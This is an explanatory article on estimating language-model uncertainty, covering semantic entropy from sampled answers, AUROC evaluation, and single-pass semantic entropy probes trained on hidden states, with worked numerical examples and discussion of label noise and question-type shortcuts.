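# Estimating a language model's uncertainty from its hidden states in a single pass

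## Measuring uncertainty by sampling several answers

A large language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Uncertainty estimation tries to give each answer a number that is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A well-known method for free-form answers asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning, which multiplies the computation for every question. Single-pass methods need less computation because they calculate a score from the model's internal state while it processes the question, or the question and one answer, without sampling any further answers. Some of these methods train a small classifier to predict the sampling method's output, and researchers commonly use the sampling method as the baseline for evaluating single-pass scores.

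### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes text as tokens. A token is often a piece of a word, three or four characters long, though very common strings have their own tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. The model uses the latest token's top-layer hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling routine picks one.

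A forward pass is one run through the model's layers. A whole prompt takes a single forward pass because the model can process all its tokens in parallel. Generating an answer takes roughly one more pass per token, since each new token has to be fed into the model before it can produce the next. The sampling routine's main setting is the temperature. Near zero, the routine picks the most probable token almost every time, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Two runs on the same question at temperature 1 can therefore produce different answers.

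### From wording to meaning

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. This is a poor measure of the model's confidence, partly because it depends on the answer's length. Each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one, so a long answer tends to be less probable than a short one, whatever its content. The usual correction is to average the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but acknowledge that it has some empirical success and little theoretical justification.

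Paraphrase is a larger problem. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates it with a question about the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The first two answers mean the same thing, and together they have probability 0.9. If we compared only the wordings, the model would seem unsure, because the two most likely answers have similar probabilities.

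Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when every outcome is equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the Paris example, the entropy is 0.94 nats over wordings and 0.33 nats over meanings. Kuhn and colleagues named the entropy over meanings "semantic entropy" and proposed a way to estimate it for answers that nobody has already sorted by meaning.

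Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to each question at temperature 1. They also sample one answer at temperature 0.1 to represent what a user would get, and they grade that answer as right or wrong. In an earlier paper, Kuhn and colleagues found that the choice of temperature could make a significant difference and got their best results at 0.5, whereas Farquhar and colleagues report no particular sensitivity to the sampling scheme.

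The method then groups the answers by entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, given the question. The test includes the question because the word "Paris" entails nothing on its own. A second model judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to classify sentence pairs. They checked the method by hand on 300 generations and found it was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on the other. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues preferred to prompt GPT-3.5. The algorithm takes the answers one at a time, compares each with a single member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

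This step can wrongly separate answers or wrongly merge them. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm separated the two answers and counted the difference as uncertainty, although it mattered little. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford group behind both papers, describes the opposite error. For a question about what encephalitis inflames, the system merged "brain" with "central nervous system", which are different answers in that context.

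The last step takes the entropy of the group shares. If *N* sampled answers fall into *K* groups, and group *k* holds *n*ₖ of them, then

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{N}.$$

If ten answers split by meaning into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three entropy terms are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, which add up to 0.80 nats. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten have different meanings, which is the maximum for a sample of that size. The score is fairly coarse because ten answers can form only 42 combinations of group sizes, so many questions get identical scores.

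This formula appears in several forms in the literature. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) divides by *K*, the number of groups, to get each group's share. The divisor must be meant to be *N*, the number of samples, because dividing by *K* in the example would give "shares" of 7/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to more than three instead of one. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) divides by *N*.

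The version above is the discrete form, which only counts answers and so doesn't need access to the model's probabilities. The standard form of Farquhar and colleagues adds up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to one. The two forms performed about equally well in their tests. The 2023 paper used a different estimator, a plain average of −log *p* over the groups, in which a group with one answer counts as much as a group with seven. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it would give 1.42, where the weighted formula gives 0.80. OATML reports that switching to the weighted formula gave much better results in practice. Both formulas give estimates based on only a few sampled answers, so both are subject to sampling error.

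Semantic entropy is a property of the question and the model together, not of any particular answer. In the 7, 2 and 1 example, the score is 0.80 whether the user sees the majority answer or the one sampled only once.

### AUROC: ranking the risky answers first

To test an uncertainty score, researchers run it on questions with known answers and check whether wrong answers get higher scores than right ones. They usually summarize the result with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A score that ranks answers at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

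Suppose a model answers five questions and gets two wrong. The wrong answers have semantic entropies of 2.30 and 0.80, and the right ones have 0, 0.33 and 1.05. That makes six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in every pair except 0.80 and 1.05, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) expresses AUROC as this same count over pairs. Its formula counts a tie as zero, while the common convention counts it as half. The difference has some effect for discrete semantic entropy, which is coarse enough to produce ties.

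AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every entropy by a hundred would leave it at 0.83. This makes it convenient for comparing methods whose scores have different units, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chooses it for that reason. It also means that a score with a high AUROC can't necessarily be read as a probability. For that, the score must be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. An entropy of 0.80 nats is not a probability, so measuring calibration this way requires first mapping entropies to probabilities, for instance by fitting a curve on questions with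 known answers, as Seifi and colleagues do.

An uncertainty score can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) reports this for chat models on multiple-choice questions. AUROC also doesn't show how common errors are. A model can have an AUROC of 0.8 whether it gets 5% or 50% of questions wrong, but the usefulness of flagging answers differs greatly between those cases. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve instead when one class is rare, but most work on hidden states reports AUROC.

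### The evidence for semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on openly available OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers from a supporting passage. Counting the distinct meanings among ten answers did nearly as well on TriviaQA (0.79) but much worse on CoQA (0.66). The model gave an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for the trivia questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. These early figures probably understate the method's performance, because OATML later found token-handling bugs that had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

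Farquhar and colleagues made the method widely known with a paper in *Nature* in June 2024. They tested six models on 400 questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and school arithmetic. The models were three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers withheld the supporting passages that some of the datasets provide, because with the passages the models made too few errors to study. The models answered in one sentence, and GPT-4 graded each answer against a reference answer. The researchers checked GPT-4's grading against human graders.

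| Method | What it uses | Mean AUROC over 30 model–dataset combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's probability that its answer is true, after it sees the sampled alternatives | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | The sampled answers' length-normalised probabilities, ungrouped | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier on the final hidden state, fitted to labels of right and wrong | 0.687 |

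Given a wrong answer and a right one, semantic entropy assigns higher uncertainty to the wrong answer about four times out of five. This fraction stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The ten-point advantage over naive entropy comes from grouping answers by meaning, since both methods start from the same samples. The paper also applied the discrete form to GPT-4, whose probabilities were unavailable at the time. The discrete form beat both baselines at identifying false claims in short biographies.

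Embedding regression is an early example of what later papers call a correctness probe, a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the model's answer is right. It needs no extra samples, but here it performed much worse than sampling. The comparison was a weak test of hidden states in general, because the classifier was trained on only 400 questions per dataset and used only the final hidden state.

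Newer work still uses semantic entropy as a baseline but no longer treats it as the best score available. In *LProp* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, semantic entropy reaches AUROCs of 0.75 with Qwen3 and 0.83 with Qwen2.5. The paper's own estimator reaches 0.81 and 0.90 on the same answers.

### Arbitrary errors and repeated errors

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect one kind of error, which they call confabulation. A confabulated answer is wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes it. In their example, a model asked for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. Sampling exposes such errors because the answers differ.

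Sampling several answers does not reveal an error that the model repeats. If training data has taught a model a popular misconception, it may give the same false answer ten times out of ten, and the semantic entropy is then zero, as it is for a fact the model has learned correctly. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases, along with systematic failures of reasoning and falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward.

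How much this matters depends on how many errors the model repeats across samples. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must be a principal category of error, because semantic entropy beat a classifier on hidden states even though the classifier could in principle detect other errors too. This argument is suggestive at best, given how little data they fitted the classifier to.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats across samples. For every wrong answer, they drew fifteen more samples at temperature 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all fifteen matched the original in meaning. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. This drop nearly follows from the definition,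 since errors selected for complete agreement have almost no room to score above correct answers. The more informative finding is that, in nine Qwen and Llama models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Sampling therefore cannot detect a greater proportion of the larger models' errors. Classifiers trained on hidden states did better than semantic entropy on self-consistent errors, with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.86, although they too did worse on these than on errors that varied.

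Reasoning also seems to make a model's wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 with the reasoning mode on and off, so that the weights stayed identical and only the written chain of working differed. The probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Several of the ten differences are too uncertain to be convincing individually, so the conclusion depends on all ten being in the same direction. The reasoning mode also made far fewer errors, and the share of problems on which the model got fewer than half its samples right dropped from 0.37 to 0.14. However, disagreement between samples is a weaker sign of the errors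 that remain.

Preference tuning also affects how much a model's answers vary. After training a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, developers train it further towards answers that people prefer. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewards answers that score highly under a reward model fitted to people's choices, whereas DPO (direct preference optimisation) raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. Both methods change the token probabilities used for sampling, and can leave a model giving the same answer every time to questions it often gets wrong.

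### Many samples, one answer, or the prompt alone

Uncertainty scores differ in how much text the model has to generate. Semantic entropy needs several complete answers and, according to OATML, takes roughly ten times the compute of a plain answer. Naive entropy and the version of P(True) that Farquhar and colleagues use need the same samples.

Other scores need only one answer. The simplest is the length-normalised probability of that answer. Seifi and colleagues use a lighter version of P(True), in which the model is given only its own answer and classifies it as true or false in one extra forward pass. A classifier can also use the hidden state at the end of the answer, which the model has already computed while generating it. Kossen and colleagues use the state at the last token before the marker that ends the answer.

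Kossen and colleagues compute a score from the prompt alone, using the hidden state at its last token after a single forward pass, before the model generates any of its reply. A system could use such a score to decline a question or send it to a search tool without first generating an answer. However, the score cannot depend on what the model goes on to write, so if the model answers the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, both answers get the same score. Semantic entropy also gives every answer to a question the same score, which is one reason to think that the hidden state at the end of the prompt might be enough to predict it.

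## How a semantic entropy probe is trained and read

Kossen and colleagues tested this idea by training a semantic entropy probe (SEP), a small linear classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts whether the question's semantic entropy is high or low. Researchers call such a classifier a probe because it reads information from hidden states without changing the model. Kossen and colleagues presented the method at a workshop at the 2024 ICML machine-learning conference.

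The procedure for training an SEP is as follows:

1. Let the model answer a question greedily, which means choosing the most probable token at every step. Store the hidden state at one layer and one token.
2. Sample ten more answers to the same question at temperature 1, group them by meaning and compute the semantic entropy.
3. Repeat this for a thousand or more questions.
4. Find the entropy threshold that best divides the questions into a low group and a high group, and label each question accordingly.
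5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the stored hidden state.

The sampling all happens during training. To score a new question, the probe needs only the hidden state.

### Collecting the training data

Kossen and colleagues took questions from four datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ Open (real Google queries). To get short answers, they prompted for a response "as briefly as possible" and included five worked examples, which led to answers of about 15 characters. To get long answers, they prompted for a single complete sentence, and the answers averaged about 100 characters. They collected 2,000 training examples for short answers and 1,000 for long ones. With ten samples and one greedy answer per question, 2,000 questions require 22,000 generated answers, plus the entailment checks.

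The sampling routine also discarded unlikely tokens. At each step, it chose from at most the 50 most probable tokens, and only as many of those as it needed to reach a total probability of 0.9. This tends to make the measured entropy lower than sampling from all tokens would.

Training an SEP doesn't require knowing the right answers, since the labels come from the model's own samples. Kossen and colleagues suggest that future work could use questions written by another language model, which would make much larger training sets possible. But any mistake in grouping the samples becomes a mistake in the labels.

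### Splitting entropy into high and low

Semantic entropy is a continuous quantity, but Kossen and colleagues train the probe on two classes. They ultimately wanted to predict whether an answer is right or wrong, which also has two classes, and they wanted a simple comparison with correctness probes. They choose the threshold γ that makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma}\left[\sum_{j:\,H_j<\gamma}\left(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}}\right)^2+\sum_{j:\,H_j\ge\gamma}\left(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}}\right)^2\right]$$

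Here *H*ⱼ is the semantic entropy of question *j*, and the two barred terms are the mean entropies of the low and high groups. The formula adds up the squared distance between each question's entropy and its group's mean. A similar rule determines where a regression tree splits its data.

Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.80, 1.89 and 2.30 nats. If the threshold lies between 0.80 and 1.89, the group means are 0.28 and 2.10, and the squared distances between each entropy and its group mean add up to 0.51. Every other split gives a larger total, so the first four questions get the label "low" and the last two get "high".

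A simpler rule is to put half the questions in each group. In the example, this would move the question at 0.80 into the high group and increase the total to 1.27. Kossen and colleagues found that an even split performed only slightly worse than the best split. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, split their training questions at the median when they apply the method to newer models. The median is an odd threshold for a model that rarely varies its answers, because if more than half the questions have zero entropy, the median is also zero. A question then goes in the high group even if only one of its ten answers differs in meaning from the rest.

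Using two classes discards information, because questions with entropies of 0 and 0.80 get the same label. Kossen and colleagues also tried soft labels, which use an S-shaped curve centred on the threshold to turn each entropy into a number between 0 and 1, but early results were no better. For sentence-length answers, removing training questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy helped slightly by leaving a clearer gap between the groups. They found this unnecessary for Llama 3 70B, the newer of the two models they used for these answers.

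### Calculating the probe's output

A logistic regression has one weight for each component of the hidden state. To score a question, the probe multiplies every component by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{high}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2.2 gives 0.9, and a sum of −2.2 gives 0.1.

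Training finds the weights and constant that minimise

$$-\sum_j\Big[y_j\ln P_j+(1-y_j)\ln(1-P_j)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where *y*ⱼ is 1 if question *j* has the label "high" and 0 if it has the label "low", and *P*ⱼ is the probe's output for that question. The sum grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The last term penalises large weights, and λ controls how strongly.

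The penalty matters because a hidden state can have more components than the training set has questions. Hidden states have 4,096 components in Llama 2 7B and 8,192 in Llama 2 70B. A linear classifier with more weights than training examples can almost always fit every label, including the mistaken ones, so a good fit to the training questions is no evidence that the probe will work on others. Kossen and colleagues used the standard penalty in the software library scikit-learn. Phillips and colleagues had only 700 training questions per dataset and made the penalty ten times stronger.

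More complicated classifiers seem to add little. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared linear probes with two kinds of small neural network on Qwen3 8B. The networks brought limited gains on full hidden states and generally did worse than linear probes on unfamiliar datasets. The linear probes reached a useful AUROC with about 128 to 256 labelled examples. These were correctness probes, so an SEP may need a different number.

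An SEP outputs the probability that a question's entropy is above the threshold. This is neither the probability that the answer is wrong nor an estimate of entropy in nats. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which applies SEPs to models that answer from retrieved documents, uses the output to approximate semantic entropy. That is reasonable for ranking questions, but the training labels don't record how far above the threshold a question's entropy lies. The threshold can also differ between models and datasets, so an output of 0.8 from one probe may correspond to more disagreement than 0.8 from another.

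### Reading the end of the prompt or the end of the answer

Kossen and colleagues trained separate probes on the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer. Their prompts all end with "Answer:", so the last prompt token is the same for every question. Its hidden state still differs between questions because it includes information from the earlier tokens.

If the probe reads the hidden state at the prompt's last token, a system can decline a question, or pass it to a search tool or a larger model, before generating an answer.

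A probe that reads the hidden state at the answer's last token can run only after the model has written a complete answer. If the system was going to answer anyway, the only extra computation is the weighted sum. The system can then show the answer, attach a warning, withhold it, or sample more answers to check it. The hidden state at this token depends on the answer as well as the question, so two different answers to the same question can get different scores.

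However, the training label is the same at both positions, because semantic entropy is a property of the question and not of any one answer. The probe is therefore not directly trained to tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question. The stored hidden states also come only from greedy answers, so if a deployed system samples at a high temperature, the probe will sometimes read an unlikely answer of a kind missing from its training data.

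The prompt can also affect a probe's accuracy. Srey and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation with the answer generally made correctness probes less accurate, even though the models' own accuracy did not fall. They recommend asking for a direct answer by default.

### Choosing the layers

A model has dozens of layers, and it isn't obvious in advance which one to read. Kossen and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer and compared the AUROCs. For their summary results, they chose the five adjacent layers with the highest average AUROC and joined those layers' hidden states into one vector, which has 20,480 components for Llama 2 7B.

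| Model | Year of release | Answer length | Layers in the model | Layers used for the SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | Short | 32 | 28–32 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | Short | 32 | 28–32 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 2024 | Short | 32 | 21–25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | Short | 80 | 76–80 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | One sentence | 80 | 74–78 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | One sentence | 80 | 76–80 |

Most of the chosen layers are near the end of the model. Choosing layers and measuring performance on the same questions makes the reported AUROC slightly too high, because the chosen layers score well on those questions partly by chance. Phillips and colleagues avoid this by choosing a single layer with five-fold cross-validation on the training questions. They divide these questions into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been tested on. They then retrain the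 probe at the best layer on all the training questions and test it on questions not used to choose the layer.

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, also read one layer at the last prompt token. They sample 32 answers to each of 4,000 questions and train a small neural network to predict the whole distribution of meanings instead of a single number. The spread of this distribution gives an uncertainty score before the model answers. Given an answer, the same distribution can also help estimate how well that answer fits the prompt, which an SEP cannot do.

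### How well the probe recovers entropy

The AUROC for recovering entropy is the probability that the probe gives a higher output for a randomly chosen high-entropy question than for a randomly chosen low-entropy one. This differs from the AUROC for detecting errors. If the model often repeats the same wrong answer, a probe could have an AUROC of 1 for recovering entropy and still miss many errors.

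When Kossen and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of short answers, the probes' AUROC generally rose towards the later layers, where it reached between 0.7 and 0.95 depending on the model and dataset. It was only slightly lower at the last prompt token, which suggests that much of the information about how widely the answers will vary is already present before the model writes its first token. The probes also predicted entropy better than correctness probes predicted correctness.

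For sentence-length answers from Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, the AUROC more often peaked at intermediate layers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly prepare the next token, which in a full sentence often depends more on grammar than on the answer's content. For example, a sentence might begin with "The" whether or not the model knows the fact that follows. In short answers, the next token is usually part of the fact. This explanation is plausible, but the five layers they selected for sentence-length answers are still close to the end of both models. The advantage of intermediate layers therefore can't have been large or consistent, even if they did best on some datasets.

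These AUROCs come from models released in 2023 and 2024. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient*, Phillips and colleagues trained SEPs on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. The probes' average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.75 on TriviaQA, 0.72 on BioASQ and 0.61 on MedicalQA, a harder set of medical questions. The probes therefore still carry a useful signal in newer small models, but the paper does not report how well they recover entropy.

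### Adding a helpful passage

If some kinds of question usually have high entropy, a probe could predict entropy well by recognising those kinds rather than by responding to the model's uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues tested for this by changing the model's uncertainty while keeping the questions the same.

Each TriviaQA question comes with a passage that makes the answer easy to work out. The researchers normally leave the passage out, but here they ran Llama 2 7B both with and without it, using a probe trained without such passages. The passage raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and reduced its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. For comparison, ten answers with seven different meanings have an entropy of about 1.84, and an eight-to-two split has an entropy of 0.50. The probe's outputs were mostly around 0.9 without the passage and shifted downwards with it.

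A probe that detected only the type or topic of the question would have given similar outputs with and without the passage, so the result is good evidence that the TriviaQA probe responds to something else. It is weaker evidence that the probe responds to uncertainty, because adding the passage also made the prompt longer and gave the model text to copy from, and a probe that responded to either change could have produced the same result. Adding an irrelevant passage of similar length would help to separate these explanations. The model would still be uncertain, so the output of a probe that measures uncertainty should stay high. Kossen and colleagues do not report such a test.

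The paper also doesn't explain why Llama 2 7B answers only 26% of TriviaQA questions correctly without the passage in this test, when it answers 64.8% correctly elsewhere. Perhaps the prompt was different. The low accuracy left more room than usual for the passage to reduce the model's uncertainty.

In *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, Han, Kossen and colleagues trained probes with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. They found that a very small set of hidden-state components predicted semantic entropy as well as the full hidden state did. Changing these components directly changed the semantic uncertainty of the model's answers, so the components influence how the model answers as well as correlating with entropy. They may still encode question type, because making the model treat an open question as a yes-or-no question would also reduce the variety of its answers.

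### Yes-or-no questions in BioASQ

On BioASQ, the probe for Llama 2 7B reached very high AUROCs even at early layers. Kossen and colleagues concluded that question type was the likely reason. BioASQ is the only one of their four datasets with a significant number of yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers.

If every sampled answer means either yes or no, the entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, even when the model is guessing at random. Ten answers to an open question can have an entropy of up to ln 10, or 2.30, if they all differ in meaning. If the threshold between low and high entropy is above 0.69, every such yes-or-no question is labelled "low", however uncertain the model is.

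Suppose 80% of the low-entropy questions in a dataset are yes-or-no questions and none of the high-entropy ones are. If we pair each low-entropy question with each high-entropy one, a classifier that only recognises yes-or-no questions would rank 80% of the pairs correctly and tie on the other 20%. Since a tie counts as half, its AUROC would be 0.90, even though it has no information about what the model knows. The high scores at early layers are consistent with a probe that detects question type, since a question's opening words, such as "Is" or "Does", often reveal its type.

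The BioASQ and added-passage results are compatible because they come from probes trained on different datasets. Logistic regression uses whatever separates the labels in its training data. In BioASQ, question type separates them well, a shortcut that is much less available in TriviaQA. Evidence that the TriviaQA probe responds to uncertainty therefore doesn't show that the BioASQ probe does.

One could measure the shortcut directly by removing the yes-or-no questions and testing again. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) did something similar for correctness in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They first trained a classifier to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly, using only the question's representation from a separate text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. Without any input from Llama, the classifier had AUROCs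 between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

They then removed questions that offer a choice between two answers from HotpotQA, one of the six. The AUROC of the question-only classifier fell from 0.68 to 0.55, close to chance, and that of a small neural network that read Llama's hidden states fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Question type had inflated the hidden-state score, but most of the signal remained. An equivalent test on BioASQ, with entropy as the target, would show how much of the SEP's score there comes from recognising yes-or-no questions.

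## Sampled answers as training labels, and their errors

The yes-or-no shortcut comes from the choice of training questions, but the labels can also be wrong. Each label is based on semantic entropy estimated from ten sampled answers. This estimate can be wrong if ten answers are too few, the entailment model groups them badly, or the sampling settings exclude some answers. Dividing the scores into high and low adds further error. Some of these errors cancel out over a large training set, but others bias the probe.

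### Too few samples

Suppose a model expresses one meaning with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The true entropy is 0.33 nats. Ten samples can give quite different estimates:

| Samples with the rarer meaning | Probability | Estimated entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 3 or more | 0.07 | Mostly 0.61 to 0.69 |

If a model gives the same answer to a question 90% of the time, ten sampled answers will all be that answer about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The question then gets a label of zero, the same as a question the model always answers the same way. With 32 samples, this would happen only 3% of the time.

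The estimates average 0.27, so they are too low as well as noisy. The errors don't cancel out, because an estimate rises by 0.18 when the rarer meaning appears twice instead of once but falls by 0.33 when it doesn't appear at all.

The shortfall grows when a model has many rare answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, whose third is one-third as likely as the first, and so on. With five meanings, the rarest appears less than once in ten samples on average, and ten samples have a 40% chance of missing it.

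They measured the error by comparing ten-sample estimates with 100-sample estimates for five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. On BioASQ, the mean squared error ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across the models. If the paper's logarithms are natural, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.4 nats, which is large for a score that can't exceed 2.30 with ten samples. The mean squared error was much smaller on HotpotQA, between 0.09 and 0.68. A hundred samples can also miss rare meanings, so the true shortfall is probably somewhat larger than these comparisons suggest.

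### Wrong groups

Grouping errors can push the estimate in either direction. If ten paraphrases all mean the same thing and the entailment model puts one in a separate group, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.33. If the answers truly split 7, 2 and 1 and the algorithm merges the two smaller groups, the estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.61. McCabe and colleagues point out that enough wrong splits could outweigh the underestimate caused by having few samples, making the final score too high.

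To check the grouping, they had a person sort 100 GPT-4o-mini answers by meaning for each of 131 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a continent. On questions where the person found more than one meaning, two versions of the entailment method agreed with the person on 84% and 85% of answer pairs. This is lower than the accuracy Kuhn and colleagues found in their own check, perhaps because questions with many correct answers are harder to sort.

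An alternative is to group answers by their embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings are close together. McCabe and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings lay within a fixed distance of each other. The grouping agreed with the person on 82% of pairs at the better distances, but on only 66% when the distance was too large.

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, try different numbers of groups and choose one that gives compact, well-separated groups, instead of using a fixed distance. They report competitive error detection without an entailment model. But the method would have two drawbacks as a source of probe labels. It tunes its settings on answers already marked right or wrong, which an SEP normally doesn't need. It also forms at least two groups unless the embeddings are practically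 identical, so ten differently worded versions of one answer would get an entropy above zero.

### Temperature and excluded tokens

Changing the temperature changes the distribution the samples come from, and therefore the entropy itself. At temperature *T*, the sampling routine raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the two meanings in the example begin with different tokens, and the first token determines the rest of the answer. At temperature 0.5, their probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.988 and 0.012. The entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.07, and ten samples all agree 88% of the time.

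Excluding unlikely tokens can have a larger effect. Kossen and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9. If the main answer's first token has a probability of 0.91, this discards every alternative, and the label is zero however many answers we sample. McCabe and colleagues sampled at the same temperature without excluding any tokens, so entropies from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

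The right setting depends on the probe's purpose. If the probe is meant to predict how much a deployed system's answers will vary, its labels should come from answers sampled with that system's settings. Keeping the unlikely tokens seems better for measuring the model's uncertainty, because they show which alternatives the model assigns some probability.

### Errors near the threshold

When a threshold splits the entropy scores into two classes, an error in a score matters only if it moves the question across the threshold. At a threshold of 0.2 nats, the example question belongs in the high group but has a 35% chance of being labeled "low". At 0.4, it belongs in the low group but has a 26% chance of being labeled "high". At 1.0, the label is always correct, because two meanings can't produce an entropy above 0.69.

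With two classes, small errors therefore don't change the labels of questions far from the threshold, but they can flip the labels of those near it. This may be why removing training questions from the middle of the range slightly improved the probes for sentence-length answers.

The shortfall is larger for questions with many rare meanings, so some of these questions can end up in the wrong group. If the shortfall were the same for every question, it would do little harm, because the threshold is fitted to the estimates and would move down with them.

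### When the errors average out

A probe sees many questions with similar hidden states, and random errors in their labels partly cancel. Let *P* be the probability that a question with a given hidden state truly has high entropy. Suppose a fraction *a* of high-entropy questions get the label "low", and a fraction *b* of low-entropy questions get the label "high". With enough data, and if a linear probe can fit the pattern, its output approaches

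$$\tilde P = b + (1-a-b)\,P.$$

If *a* and *b* are the same for all questions and add up to less than one, a higher *P* always gives a higher output. The probe then ranks questions as it would with perfect labels, and only its probabilities are wrong. With *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0, for example, a question that certainly has high entropy gets an output of 0.65. Noise makes the ranking less accurate when the training set is small, but adding questions reduces this problem.

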